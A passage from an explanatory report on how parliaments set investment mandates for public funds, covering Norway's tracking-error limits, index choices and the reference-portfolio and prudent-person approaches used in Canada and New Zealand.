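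The ministry holds bonds to steady the fund, to provide cash for rebalancing and to earn extra return for taking risk. To test the first purpose, the bank calculated the volatility from 1995 to 2025 of a fund with 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in different kinds of bonds. Volatility was between 10.7 and 11.5 percent in every case, compared with 15.3 percent for shares alone. The kind of bond mattered more in the three crises the bank studied (the dotcom crash, the financial crisis and the pandemic), when government bonds tended to rise as shares fell, while corporate bonds fell along with shares. None of the three was an inflation shock, which can hurt shares and government bonds together.

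To estimate how much cash rebalancing needs, the bank simulated 2,000 fifty-year histories by drawing at random from monthly American returns since 1973. The largest sale of bonds in a single rebalancing averaged 5.5 percent of the fund's value, and in one history out of 20 it was 10.7 percent or more. Both figures are below the 15 percent of the fund's benchmark that government bonds would make up under the proposal, but they assume a steady flow of cash from maturing bonds. Without that cash, the average doubles to 11.1 percent. Drawing months at random also tends to break up long slumps, so the true need could be higher.

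Reuters calculated that the proposal would take nearly 80 billion dollars out of US Treasuries, as reported in Wealth Professional's *A European wealth fund proposes cutting US Treasuries by nearly US$80 billion*. Other American bonds would replace most of the Treasuries, and the dollar's weight in the bond index would stay just above 50 percent. The bank estimates that the whole package would raise expected return and lower volatility only slightly, so the strongest argument for it may be that a more standard index is easier for outsiders to check.

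The question about shares was whether the index had come to depend too much on a few American technology companies. In one of Norges Bank's stress tests, AI fails to deliver the productivity gains investors expect. The estimated loss rose from 18 percent of the fund in the 2024 version to 35 percent in the 2025 version. The bank nevertheless advised against a cap on any country, industry or company. An industry cap would miss companies outside the technology sector whose share prices also depend on AI, and a company could escape a cap by splitting in two.

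The bank also tested caps on company weights, using world share prices from 1994 to June 2026. Without a cap, the average return was 8.80 percent a year. Limiting each company to 0.25 percent of the index lowered it to 8.67 percent and slightly raised volatility, while a 3 percent limit gave 8.82 percent. These differences are small, and the period ends after several years in which the largest companies did exceptionally well, so the test was likely to favour having no cap.

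A longer comparison of American shares gives a little more reason for concern. Over the last 50 years, shares returned almost the same on average in the decade after high concentration as after low concentration, 7.4 against 7.6 percent a year above the risk-free rate. But the worst decade after high concentration lost 5.5 percent a year, while the worst after low concentration gained 2.6 percent. There have been few separate episodes, and the pattern nearly disappears in data going back to 1926, so it would be a mistake to build a rule on it.

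The bank concluded that the owner must accept concentration as part of a market-weighted index. It suggested considering more unlisted assets instead, and agreed with the council that the ministry should regularly assess a wider range of asset classes. Parliament should examine the suggestion about unlisted assets closely, because they would also give the bank more discretion and tie less of the fund to a published index.

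The ministry has asked the Expert Council to report by 25 January 2027 on much the same bond questions, and on the fund's purpose and how much risk the owner can tolerate. The ministry does not have to follow the bank's advice. In 2012 the bank proposed removing inflation-linked government bonds from the index, but the ministry kept them. Once the Storting had endorsed a change, the bank would phase in the trades. It estimates that the trades for the bond proposal would have a one-off cost of no more than about NOK 750 million.

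## Limiting how far the manager may depart from the index

Once a parliament has chosen the index, the mandate must state how far the manager may depart from it. Norway relies mainly on a limit of 1.25 percentage points on forecast tracking error. The freedom this gives the manager depends on which years of prices the forecast uses, and a manager can exceed the limit without trading.

### Two ways to calculate tracking error

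The backward-looking (ex post) version starts from a series of active returns, a₁ to aₙ, with average ā:

tracking error = √{[(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)²] / (n − 1)}

Dividing by n − 1 rather than n corrects for estimating the average from the same data, and matters only when the series is short. For the invented fund with four years of returns, dividing by n gave 1 point, while dividing by n − 1 gives 1.15. Analysts who have monthly returns multiply the result by the square root of 12 to get a yearly figure. This method assumes that one month's active return is independent of the next.

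The forward-looking (ex ante) version starts from what the fund holds today. An asset's active weight is its share of the fund minus its share of the benchmark. Let w be the list of active weights, which add up to zero, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair moves together. Then:

expected tracking error = √(w′Σw)

Suppose a manager holds 66 percent shares and 34 percent bonds against a 70/30 index. The active weights are −0.04 and +0.04. With the illustrative figures used earlier (volatilities of 15 and 6 percent and a correlation of 0.2), the calculation is:

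w′Σw = 0.04² × (15² + 6² − 2 × 0.2 × 15 × 6) = 0.0016 × 225 = 0.36

The square root is 0.60 percentage points.

The GPFG's index has about 26,600 securities, which form more than 350 million pairs. Managers of portfolios this large usually estimate Σ from a smaller number of common influences, such as countries, industries and interest rates.

The same limit also allows very different behaviour in different markets. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Tracking error* simulates a manager who holds 90 percent of the companies in an equally weighted share index. The tracking error was 1.8 percentage points with 50 companies in the index and 0.1 with 7,500, because surprises at individual companies largely cancelled out in the larger index. A ministry that copied Norway's limit of 1.25 percentage points for a fund invested in a small home market would therefore give its manager much less room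 to depart from the index than Norges Bank has.

### What one standard deviation promises

At the end of 2025, the GPFG's expected tracking error was 0.37 percentage points. Finansdepartementet converts this into money. If active returns follow a normal distribution, the gap between the fund and its benchmark should be smaller than NOK 79 billion in two years out of three, and the fund should fall behind by more than that in one year out of six. If Norges Bank used the whole limit of 1.25 points, the corresponding figure would be about NOK 266 billion. This figure is more useful to a parliament than the limit in percentage points, provided members understand that the fund could fall behind by more than this about once every six years without the manager breaking any rule.

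Like R-squared, tracking error does not register a steady gap between the fund and its benchmark.

Assuming that active returns follow a normal distribution is less safe than it may appear. The same ministry article reports the kurtosis of monthly active returns at Norway's smaller domestic fund, which measures how often extreme values occur. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fund's was 2.5 in the calm years from 2011 to 2014, but 11.8 over the longer period from 2007, which includes the financial crisis. The extremes in those years were more often gains than losses, but the fund can't rely on that happening again.

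### How a limit can force a sale

Suppose the volatility of shares and bonds doubles while the manager still holds 66 percent in shares. Every entry in Σ becomes four times as large, and the expected tracking error rises from 0.60 to 1.20 points. At 2.1 times normal volatility it passes 1.25, and the manager breaks the limit without making a trade.

The manager can't reduce market volatility, so it can only get back within the limit by moving closer to the index. At 2.5 times normal volatility, the largest allowed gap in the share allocation falls from 4 percentage points to 3.3. The manager in the example would have to buy shares, but one who held 74 percent in shares, with the same tracking error, would have to sell shares worth 0.67 percent of the fund. For a fund as large as the GPFG, that means selling about NOK 142 billion of shares in a market that was probably already falling. A manager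 who held more hard-to-trade assets than the index, such as the bonds of weak companies, would have the same problem.

This behaviour is procyclical, meaning it follows the market's swings and may amplify them. Norges Bank argued in a letter to the ministry in November 2025 that the reward for taking risk tends to rise with volatility, so a fund could have to cut risk just when taking it would pay best.

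The doubling in the example is realistic. At the end of 2014, the smaller domestic fund had an expected tracking error of about 0.5 points, calculated from prices in 2012–2014. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance recalculated the figure for the same holdings using prices from 2007–2009 and got 1.0. Shares tend to move together more closely in a crisis, so a manager's choice of shares matters less, but this effect was too small to offset the rise in volatility.

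A long estimation window, such as the three years of prices Norges Bank uses, slows the process down. If all 156 weeks count equally and volatility suddenly doubles, the measured tracking error of the manager in the example would be only 0.67 points after three months and 0.85 after a year. With a three-month window, it would reach the full 1.20 after three months. The long window gives a manager time to avoid a hasty sale, but it understates the risk while a crisis is building and overstates it long after markets have calmed down. The GPFG's expected tracking error fell from 50 basis points at the 2021 review to 41 in September 2025. Norges Bank attributes this mainly to the pandemic dropping out of the window, so most of the fall does not indicate that the manager became more cautious.

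The choice of window is therefore part of the limit, and whoever controls the method has some control over the manager's freedom. Under the 2017 version of the mandate, Norges Bank chose the method, but the Norwegian Ministry of Finance had to approve it. If the bank changed a method used for its public risk figures, it had to explain why and publish figures on the old basis for another two years. This disclosure rule takes little work to follow, and any parliament could copy it.

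The same mandate softened the limit by requiring the bank to organise its management "with the aim that" expected tracking error stays within 1.25 points. After a breach, the bank had to assess without undue delay how to return within the limit in an appropriate and cost-effective way, and to inform the ministry if the breach was material. It did not have to sell immediately. This sensibly avoids panic selling, but the ministry then has to judge whether the market or the manager caused the breach. It can check by asking for the tracking error of today's holdings at last year's volatilities. If that figure is close to last year's tracking error, the market caused the breach.

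### How Norway's limit has moved

Norway's limit was 1.5 percentage points through 2010. After the fund's losses in 2008, the government proposed lowering it to 1.0, with room for deviations in exceptional circumstances, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Report on the management of the Government Pension Fund in 2009*. It did not propose fully passive management, which the ministry expected to add unnecessary costs. The lower limit took effect with a new mandate on 1 January 2011. The ministry raised it to 1.25 in 2016, and it has stayed there since.

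Norges Bank has used about a third of the limit. Expected tracking error averaged 43 basis points over the five years to September 2025. Actual tracking error for 2021–2025 was 45 basis points, so the model's forecasts were about right for the period as a whole. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported in 2022 that an expert group appointed by the ministry had called for an inquiry into why the fund used so little of its limit.

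The bank says it wants to be able to keep its positions when markets turn rough and add to them when opportunities arise. In the November letter it called the present limit sufficient but suggested that a higher one might be needed later, because more volatile markets would use up more of the limit even if its investments stayed the same. This is not a strong case for a change on the figures so far. Volatility would have to triple, and stay tripled for the whole three-year window, to bring the figure from 41 basis points to 125. The domestic fund's figure only doubled when the ministry applied prices from the financial crisis.

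But a limit that leaves room for thousands of small positions can still rule out a single large one. In January 2026 a journalist asked Nicolai Tangen about a possible bubble in artificial intelligence, and he answered that NBIM could not simply sell out of the AI companies: "We do not have that kind of risk budget" (IPE, 2026). The fund's eight largest shareholdings, all technology companies, made up 20 percent of its value. Suppose the benchmark holds about as much of them, and the difference between their return and the rest of the fund's has a volatility of 15 percent. Selling them all would then give a tracking error of 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points. The limit would allow the manager to sell shares in these companies worth a little over 8 percent of the fund, and only if it followed the index everywhere else.

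If a parliament has chosen to hold the whole market, the limit should mean that a manager who is worried about a large part of it has to persuade the parliament to change the index.

### Why property fits the measure badly

The GPFG's benchmark contains no unlisted property, so every building the fund buys uses up some of the limit. Listed and unlisted property together made up only 3.4 percent of the fund in September 2025, but property alone had an expected tracking error of 0.31 percentage points at the end of the year, according to Finansdepartementet. The figure was 0.16 for all of the fund's stock and bond picking, and 0.04 for the portfolios that stay close to the index and hold most of the money. These figures add up to more than the fund's total of 0.37 because the strategies partly offset each other.

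Buildings have no weekly price, so Norges Bank has to model their returns by combining valuations with the prices of similar listed investments, as its *Regulation of unlisted investments in the management mandate* (2023) explains. A short-lived fall in the stock market can therefore make a building's measured risk jump even though its tenants and rent have not changed. With shares, the manager could respond by trading, but nobody can sell part of an office block within a week at a fair price. If the property pushed the fund over its limit, the manager would have to shrink its positions in shares and bonds instead, even if they were good ones.

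The measure also penalises diversification. Suppose the fund sells shares worth 4 percent of its value and buys property with the same volatility of 15 percent and a correlation of 0.2 with bonds:

| Correlation between property and shares | Tracking error | Fund volatility |
|---|---|---|
| No property | 0 | 11.00% |
| 0.9 | 0.27 points | 10.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 points | 10.73% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 points | 10.56% |

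The property investments that steady the fund most also add the most tracking error. A manager close to the tracking-error limit would therefore have a reason to choose property that behaves like the stock market.

Norges Bank ran into the limit more directly when it sought permission in 2023 to buy unlisted companies. It simulated how much tracking error the fund would have if it moved different amounts into private equity funds, which buy and later sell such companies:

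| Share of fund in unlisted companies | Expected tracking error, mid-2023 | Highest since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 points | 0.46 points |
| 1% | 0.40 points | 0.61 points |
| 3% | 0.76 points | 1.23 points |
| 5% | 1.20 points | 1.94 points |

The bank concluded that an allocation of 3 percent was possible within the limit. But the right-hand column shows that 3 percent would have left a margin of only 0.02 points at the worst moment, in a period that does not include the financial crisis. With 5 percent, the fund would have broken the limit at times, with no quick way to get back under it.

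The bank also described the option of excluding unlisted assets from the tracking-error limit and instead capping how much they may change the fund's total volatility. It has raised the idea of controlling total risk several times since 2014 but has not yet asked for the change.

### When a manager optimizes only against the index

The 66/34 and 74/26 portfolios both have a tracking error of 0.60 points, but their total volatilities are 10.5 and 11.5 percent. A limit on tracking error alone lets the manager choose either one. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the index will usually prefer the riskier one, because shares have the higher expected return.

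Richard Roll, an American financial economist, worked out the general case in *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error* (1992). He considered a manager who seeks the highest expected active return for a given tracking error and ignores total risk. The best active weights for such a manager turn out not to depend on the benchmark at all. They lean towards assets with high expected returns whatever the owner already holds. If T is the tracking error, the fund's total variance is:

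fund variance = benchmark variance + T² + 2 × T × (μ_B − μ_MV) / √d

Here μ_B is the benchmark's expected return, and μ_MV is the expected return of the least volatile portfolio of the same assets. The constant d is positive and depends on the assets' expected returns and covariances. An index with 70 percent in shares normally has a higher expected return than the least volatile portfolio, so the last term is positive and the manager raises the fund's total risk above the benchmark's. Roll also showed that this manager will never hold an efficient portfolio if the benchmark is inefficient, meaning that another portfolio offers the same expected return with less risk.

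The example has only shares and bonds, so the manager buys more shares. Using the entire 1.25 points this way raises the share allocation to 78.3 percent and the fund's volatility from 11.0 to 12.1 percent. The earlier estimate of 11.07 percent, also with the limit fully used, was for departures from the index that were unrelated to the market. On a fund of NOK 21,268 billion, the increase to 12.1 percent adds nearly NOK 230 billion to a one-standard-deviation swing. The 2017 mandate would have allowed that share allocation, since its separate band for shares ran from 50 to 80 percent.

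The GPFG's record shows signs of a mild version of this. Over the 20 years to 2025, the fund's volatility was 9.24 percent, against 9.00 percent for the benchmark. After subtracting what the extra market risk would have earned, Finansdepartementet finds that the fund's average active return falls to 0.01 percentage points a year. Over the last five years, the fund was less volatile than its benchmark, at 9.50 against 9.79 percent, and the adjusted active return was 0.30 points. Neither adjusted return is statistically distinguishable from zero, but together the two periods suggest that the manager's appetite for market risk has varied under a limit that couldn't measure the difference.

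Philippe Jorion, another financial economist, proposed a remedy in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (2003). The owner keeps the tracking-error limit and also requires that the fund's total volatility not exceed the benchmark's. Jorion showed that all the portfolios with a given tracking error form an ellipse when plotted by expected return and variance. Because the ellipse is fairly flat near the top, a manager can often greatly reduce total risk while giving up little expected return.

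Jorion's extra limit would hardly affect a manager who picks stocks. If the picks are unrelated to the market and have a tracking error of 1 percentage point, they raise the illustrative fund's variance by 1. The manager can bring the variance back to the benchmark's level by lowering the share allocation from 70 to 69.6 percent. But a manager whose only strategy is to hold more shares than the index would have to abandon it.

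A parliament that adopts Jorion's remedy should tie the ceiling to the benchmark's volatility rather than to a fixed figure such as 11 percent. If market volatility doubled, a fixed ceiling would force the fund to sell about half its shares, which would do far more harm than the tracking-error limit could. Property is also a problem, because valuers adjust their estimates slowly. A fund that owns many buildings therefore appears less volatile than it is, and a limit on measured volatility could encourage the manager to buy more of them. The ministry would have to require adjusted figures for such assets, like those Norges Bank already uses in its tracking-error forecasts.

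Recent changes in how the fund finances its property show why total risk needs watching. When Norges Bank buys property, it decides which shares and bonds to sell. During 2025 it reduced the proportion of listed property financed by selling shares from 76 to 48 percent. Finansdepartementet estimates that carrying through the bank's changes to property financing in the actual portfolio would raise the fund's equity share by about 0.8 percentage points. In the illustrative fund, that would add about 0.1 points to total volatility. This is a small move away from the level of risk that the Storting endorsed, and the ministry still relies mainly on the tracking-error limit to guard against such moves.

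### Rare losses and other gaps

Tracking error describes ordinary years, so Norges Bank's Executive Board also limits the fund's expected shortfall relative to the benchmark, to cover rare ones. Expected shortfall is the average amount by which the fund would fall behind the benchmark in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes, roughly one year in 40. The model uses prices going back to 2007, so the calculation always includes the financial crisis. The limit is 375 basis points. The bank measured 111 basis points in September 2025 and 101, or about NOK 215 billion, at the end of the year.

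If active returns followed a bell curve, the expected shortfall would be 2.3 times the tracking error. In September 2025 it was 2.7 times, although the comparison is rough because the two measures cover different periods. If Norges Bank had scaled up all its positions by the same proportion, it would have reached the tracking-error limit first, with an expected shortfall of about 340 basis points. The expected-shortfall limit therefore matters mainly if the manager turns to strategies that earn a little in most years and occasionally lose a lot.

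The ministry called for this limit when it was planning to raise the tracking-error limit to 1.25. Norges Bank's *Amendments to the mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2016) accepted the idea, but the bank wanted enough leeway to avoid unfavourable trades in extreme markets. Under the rule the board adopted, if extreme volatility threatens to cause a breach, the chief executive must recommend measures without undue delay, and the board decides what to do.

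The ministry's mandate also requires the board to set limits on risks that tracking error captures poorly. Norges Bank's *Investment Mandate* (2019) included these:

| Limit | Level in 2019 | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the index | At least 60% for shares and for bond issuers | Large departures that the risk model treats as harmless |
| Size of a holding | At most 1.5% of the fund in one company's shares | A fraud or collapse with no warning in past prices |
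| Low-rated borrowers | At most 0.5% of the bond portfolio in one issuer, or 2% if it is a government | Defaults, which are rare until they happen |
| Liquidity | At least 7.5% of the fund in US, UK, French, German and Japanese government bonds | Assets that the fund can't sell quickly in a crisis |
| Leverage | At most 5% of the share and bond portfolios | Small price differences that borrowing turns into large bets |
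| Counterparties | At most 0.75% of the fund exposed to any one | A bank that fails while it owes the fund money |

Overlap is the simplest of these to check. It is the sum, across all securities, of the smaller of each security's weight in the fund and its weight in the index. At the end of 2025 the overlap was 87.0 percent for shares and 77.5 percent for bonds. If a manager sells one class of a company's shares and buys another class whose price has always moved almost identically, the tracking error is close to zero, but the overlap falls by the full amount of the switch. Tracking error can also rise without any fall in overlap. Since the limit applies to shares and bonds separately, a manager could move from 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds to 60/40 without reducing either overlap, so a mandate also needs a band for the share allocation.

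Limits on the size of a holding need regular revision. The fund's eight largest shareholdings now average 2.5 percent of its value, so the 2019 ceiling of 1.5 percent would force the manager to cut them sharply. The manager would then be betting heavily against the biggest companies in the index, even though the ceiling was meant to prevent concentrated bets. A cap on how far a holding may exceed its index weight would work better.

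Under the 2017 mandate, the board had to show the ministry any change to these limits at least four weeks in advance, but it did not need approval. This arrangement leaves the technical work to those with the expertise, but it also lets the manager's own board decide how strict the manager's limits are. A parliament that wants more control could ask the ministry to set the overlap floor instead of the board. The floor doesn't tighten when markets become volatile, and anyone with the fund's holdings and the index weights can check whether the fund meets it without a risk model.

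## Leaving more to the manager: reference portfolios and the prudent person rule

Norway's mandate names an index and limits how far the manager may depart from it. Canada and New Zealand give the managers of their large public funds much more room. The law in each country sets a general standard of care, and the fund's board turns that standard into a reference portfolio, a simple, low-cost mix of listed shares and bonds that sets how much risk the fund should take. The manager may buy office blocks, toll roads or whole companies, provided the fund stays within the risk its board has accepted. The reference portfolio's return also shows what the owner could have earned with hardly any staff.

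### Two boards that set their own risk

CPP Investments manages the reserves of the Canada Pension Plan, which stood at C$793.3 billion in March 2026. According to the Canadian Shield Institute's *CPPIB Report Card*, its legal mandate is only to seek "a maximum rate of return, without undue risk of loss", taking into account whatever may affect the plan's funding. The board decides how much risk is undue. The plan's main account had a target of 65 percent shares and 35 percent bonds in fiscal 2007 (CPP Investments, 2025). In fiscal 2015 the board approved a move, in steps, to 85 percent shares and 15 percent bonds.

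With the illustrative volatilities used earlier, that change raises the fund's volatility from 10.4 to 13.0 percent. This is a bigger increase in risk than either of the two that the Storting endorsed for Norway's fund, and the Canadian parliament did not have to vote on it.

Regular reviews limit the board's choice of target. They take place at least once every three years, after the government's chief actuary has reported on the plan's finances. Analysts simulate 75 years of contributions and benefits at several levels of risk and give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The last review, in fiscal 2024, left the target at 85/15. A newer account, which pays for an expansion of the plan and must be fully funded in advance, has a target of 55/45 because investment losses would affect it more.

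CPP Investments also publishes the lowest level of risk that it expects to sustain the plan at current contribution rates, and few other funds publish a comparable figure. For the main account this is 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, up from 50/50 before fiscal 2025, because it now expects lower returns. A member of parliament can therefore ask why the fund takes the risk of an 85/15 portfolio when 60/40 might be enough.

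The 85/15 target covers the fund's total risk, including the risk added by active strategies. Norway instead caps tracking error and relies on the index to set the rest of the risk. The Canadian approach lets the fund hold a mix of assets nothing like its reference portfolio. The long-term plan for the main account has 28 percent in listed shares, 23 percent in private equity, 41 percent in listed bonds, 14 percent in other lending and 26 percent in property, infrastructure and similar assets. These add up to 132 percent of the account's net value, and the fund finances the excess largely by borrowing. In March 2025, CPP Investments estimated that the main account would lose more than 17 percent, or C$112 billion, in at most one year out of 20.

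New Zealand's fund, which will help pay for future state pensions, has a similar structure. A public body, the Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation, manages it. The Guardians' *Statement of Performance Expectations* (2026) sets out their legal duties: to invest on a prudent, commercial basis, follow best practice, maximise returns without undue risk to the fund as a whole, and avoid harming New Zealand's reputation as a responsible member of the world community. Their board sets the reference portfolio, currently 80 percent shares and 20 percent bonds, and reviews it about every five years. The board also sets investment constraints, and a risk allocation policy governs how much active risk the managers may take within them.

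The Guardians break their expected return into parts that an outsider can follow:

| Source of return | Expected, per year |
|---|---|
| Short-term government bills | 4.25% |
| Extra return from the reference portfolio, after costs of 0.20% | 2.05% |
| Extra return from active management | 0.90% |
| Total | 7.20% |

The figure for active management was 1.0 percent until July 2026, according to the NZ Super Fund, and it applies to averages over 20 years. In the year to June 2025, the fund beat its reference portfolio by 0.98 percentage points, or NZ$745 million. Global SWF's *CY25 Early Results* put the lead for the calendar year 2025 at roughly 1.4 points. Two overlapping good years are weak evidence of skill, but the comparison is easy to understand because anybody could have bought the 80/20 mix.

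### How a toll road takes the place of shares and bonds

A reference portfolio contains no private assets. To buy a private asset without changing the fund's risk, the manager sells a mix of listed shares and bonds that should behave like the new asset.

Suppose a fund of C$100 billion holds 85 billion in shares and 15 billion in bonds and wants to buy a toll road for 10 billion. Its analysts judge that the road's value moves like a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, since traffic depends on the economy but tolls bring in steady income. The fund therefore sells 6 billion of shares and 4 billion of bonds. If it bought a private company with large debts instead, the 10 billion investment might gain or lose as much as 13 billion of listed shares would. The fund would then sell 13 billion of shares and put the remaining 3 billion into bonds.

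| C$ billion | Listed shares | Bonds | Private asset | Total exposure to shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| After buying the toll road | 79 | 11 | 10 | 85 |
| After buying the company instead | 72 | 18 | 10 | 85 |

The securities the fund sold also become the yardstick for the purchase. If shares return 8 percent the next year and bonds 3 percent, the 6 billion of shares and 4 billion of bonds would have earned 600 million. A toll road that earns 700 million after costs has added 100 million.

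But the result depends heavily on the analysts' judgement. If the road moves like a mix of 90 percent shares and 10 percent bonds, the fund should have sold 9 billion of shares and 1 billion of bonds, which would have earned 750 million. In that case, the road has lost 50 million against its yardstick, and the fund is carrying the share risk of an 88/12 portfolio while reporting 85/15. Nobody can quickly settle which mix is right, because a toll road has no daily price, and the people who choose the mix usually work for the manager.

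In practice CPP Investments keeps a pool of mostly liquid securities, the Balancing Portfolio, and trades in it when the fund's overall exposures drift too far from their targets, rather than pairing every purchase with its own sale. To measure results, it matches each strategy with listed indices. Private equity outside Asia has to beat an index of developed-market shares with borrowing added. Property has to beat an index of listed property companies, and infrastructure a blend of infrastructure shares and Canadian government bonds. Managers have to keep working on this matching. CPP Investments reviews the indices every year, and the Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation list more accurate risk-matching among their priorities for 2026/27, more than 20 years after they began investing.

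A limit on total risk avoids the difficulty that Norway's tracking-error limit creates for property, because the manager is free to buy a building that lowers the fund's total risk. But the owner has to trust the manager's estimate of how risky the building is.

### Canada's change of yardstick

Until fiscal 2024, CPP Investments used its reference portfolios both to state the fund's risk and to judge its results. In fiscal 2025 it renamed them Market Risk Targets and kept them only for the first purpose. To judge results it introduced Benchmark Portfolios, which combine the listed indices for all its strategies according to how much money it plans to put in each. It also applied the new yardstick to past years, back to fiscal 2016. The figures in CPP Investments' annual report show how much the choice matters:

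| Period to March 2025 | One year | Ten years, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, after costs | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Market Risk Targets (the old yardstick) | 13.4% | 9.1% |
| Benchmark Portfolios (the new yardstick) | 10.9% | about 6.9% |

Over ten years the fund trailed its old benchmark by 0.8 percentage points a year and beat the new one, the Benchmark Portfolios, by 1.4. CPP Investments expects the Benchmark Portfolios to return slightly more than the old benchmark in the long run, because they are more diversified. But in these ten years they returned about 2.2 points a year less, mainly because American shares did so well.

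Morningstar's *CPP's Benchmark Change Draws Ire* quotes critics of the change. Rachel Wasserman, a corporate governance lawyer, thinks the new benchmark is easier to beat. Alexander Beath, a pension consultant, makes a point that seems more important: the new benchmark doesn't measure the manager's largest decision. CPP Investments chose to hold fewer listed shares than the 85/15 mix and to spread the money over other assets. The new benchmark includes that choice, so if it turns out badly, the benchmark falls along with the fund. The annual report estimates how the fund's overall risk and asset mix have affected its return, but the estimate combines the loss from diversifying with a larger gain from holding more shares than the 60/40 minimum.

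Michel Leduc, CPP Investments' chief corporate affairs officer, replied that the change had been years in the making and was not a response to poor results. He also pointed out, correctly, that the fund did badly on the new measure too, which weakens the charge that the organisation simply chose a benchmark it could beat. In fiscal 2026 the fund returned 7.8 percent while the Benchmark Portfolios returned 13.2 percent, a gap worth roughly C$40 billion. The chief investment officer, Ed Cass, defended the result in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The mission is to pay pensions, says CPP Investments CIO*, saying that the fund had declined to chase a narrow rally in American technology shares. BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments posts 0.5% loss for Q2, weighed down by fixed-income losses* (2026) reported that the fund then lost 0.5 percent in the second quarter of fiscal 2027, when higher yields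 hurt its bonds.

The change to staff pay is harder to defend. Bonuses depend partly on a score for the whole fund, which used to give equal weight to the fund's return and its performance against the benchmark. In fiscal 2025 CPP Investments added progress on "strategic objectives", which is a matter of judgement and counts for 20 percent. In fiscal 2026 the scores were 1.05 for return, 0.81 for performance against the benchmark and 1.8 for strategic objectives. If the first two now count for 40 percent each, the total is 1.10, which matches the published figure. The old formula would have given 0.93.

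CPP Investments also makes a more general argument against relying on a single benchmark. A July 2026 paper from its research institute, summarised in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *A winning portfolio can still look like a loser, CPP Investments warns*, models a diversified fund whose strategy really does add about 1 percentage point a year. The fund still has a 29.8 percent chance of trailing its benchmark over ten years, compared with 6.5 percent for a fund that stays closer to the benchmark.

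If returns follow a normal distribution, the 29.8 percent implies a tracking error of about 6 percentage points, nearly five times the Norwegian cap. By the arithmetic used for the invented fund at the start, it would take about 140 years for an average gain of 1 point to exceed zero by two margins of uncertainty. The paper is therefore right that a bad decade does not prove that the manager failed, but a good decade wouldn't prove much either. A parliament that allows departures this large gives up most of its ability to learn from results.

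The paper suggests looking at pensions instead. The lowest contribution rate that would sustain the main plan has fallen from 9.54 to roughly 9.19 percent of earnings since the previous actuarial report, and the government has proposed cutting the rate that workers and employers actually pay. This is good news for Canadians and is the fund's purpose. But we can learn little from it about active management, because a passive fund would have benefited from the same rising markets.

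Active management is also expensive. In fiscal 2025, CPP Investments spent C$1.76 billion on operations, C$1.76 billion on management fees, C$2.22 billion on performance fees and C$0.73 billion on transactions, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP Investments shifts strategy benchmarks as assets hit $714.4bn in fiscal 2025*. The total was about C$6.5 billion, or a little under 1 percent of the fund's average value that year. A passive 85/15 fund would have cost about C$1.3 billion at the 0.20 percent that New Zealand's Guardians assume for their own reference portfolio. The active strategies therefore had to earn about C$5 billion more than the passive fund, before costs, just to match it.

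Active management of the Canada Pension Plan's fund has roughly broken even over the long run. *Canada Pension Plan Falls Short of Indexed Benchmark*, by the economist Alicia Munnell, compares the fund with the 85/15 mix from 2006, when active management began, to 2024. The fund fell behind by about 0.1 points a year, or C$42.7 billion in total, while its staff grew from 100 to 2,125. Munnell warns that the result is very sensitive to the final year, since American shares had just soared. A comparison that ended after a crash would probably have favoured the fund, which is built to lose less than the stock market when share prices fall.

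A parliament can avoid much of this argument by choosing a simple benchmark itself and keeping it. CalPERS, the pension fund for public employees in California, has adopted the same total-portfolio style of management as CPP Investments but still measures the whole fund against 75 percent shares and 25 percent bonds. In Canada, the government sets the reference portfolio for PSP Investments, which manages pension money for federal employees, and PSP adds a more detailed benchmark that reflects the assets it holds. The Canadian Shield Institute's *PSP Investments* gives the ten-year returns as 8.2 percent a year for the government's portfolio, 8.4 for the detailed benchmark and 8.8 for the fund. PSP's choice of asset mix therefore added about 0.2 percentage points a year, and its choice of investments about 0.4. If the asset mix had done badly, the detailed benchmark would have returned less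 than the government's portfolio.

### From a court in Boston to European pension law

The phrases "undue risk" and "prudent, commercial basis" in the Canadian and New Zealand mandates belong to the tradition of the prudent person rule, which replaces numerical limits with a legal duty to invest with care, skill and diversification. The rule goes back to an 1830 Massachusetts case, *Harvard College v. Amory*. A trustee had bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and the charities due to inherit the money sued him. The court refused to make him pay. It held that a trustee must act as prudent people do when they manage their own affairs, aiming for lasting investment rather than speculation.

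In the following century, many American states gave trustees a legal list of permitted investments, mostly government bonds and mortgages, because this seemed safer. The prudence rule gradually returned. In 1974 the Employee Retirement Income Security Act applied a version of it to private company pensions and required the skill of someone familiar with such work, which is more than ordinary good sense. In the early 1990s the American Law Institute restated the rule for trusts generally, so that trustees had to consider the portfolio as a whole. A risky asset could now be prudent if it balanced the others.

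Courts judge a trustee's prudence by how the trustee investigated and chose an investment, not by whether it made money, according to James Baldwin, a lawyer for the state of Alaska, in *Power of the Legislature to authorize Board of Trustees* (2005). A manager who loses a third of the fund can therefore still have acted prudently.

The European Union adopted the rule for workplace pension funds in 2003 and kept it in the 2016 directive, IORP II, which member states had to put into national law by January 2019. The directive requires funds to invest in the best long-term interests of their members and to look after the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the whole portfolio. It still bars a fund from putting more than 5 percent of its portfolio into the employer that sponsors it, since workers could otherwise lose their jobs and their pensions together. Member states may add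 their own limits if they can justify them, but they can't stop a fund from holding up to 70 percent in shares and corporate bonds.

The evidence that prudence rules produce better results is suggestive at best. In *Prudent Person Rules or Quantitative Restrictions?* (2002), the economist E. Philip Davis found that pension funds under prudence rules tended to hold more shares and foreign assets than funds under numerical limits, and generally earned higher returns after inflation. But he compared only a few countries, in a period when shares did well. The countries with prudence rules, such as the United States and Britain, also had larger stock markets and a longer habit of investing in them. Some funds under numerical limits held far fewer shares than the limits allowed, so caution, accounting rules or supervisors' behaviour must also have mattered.

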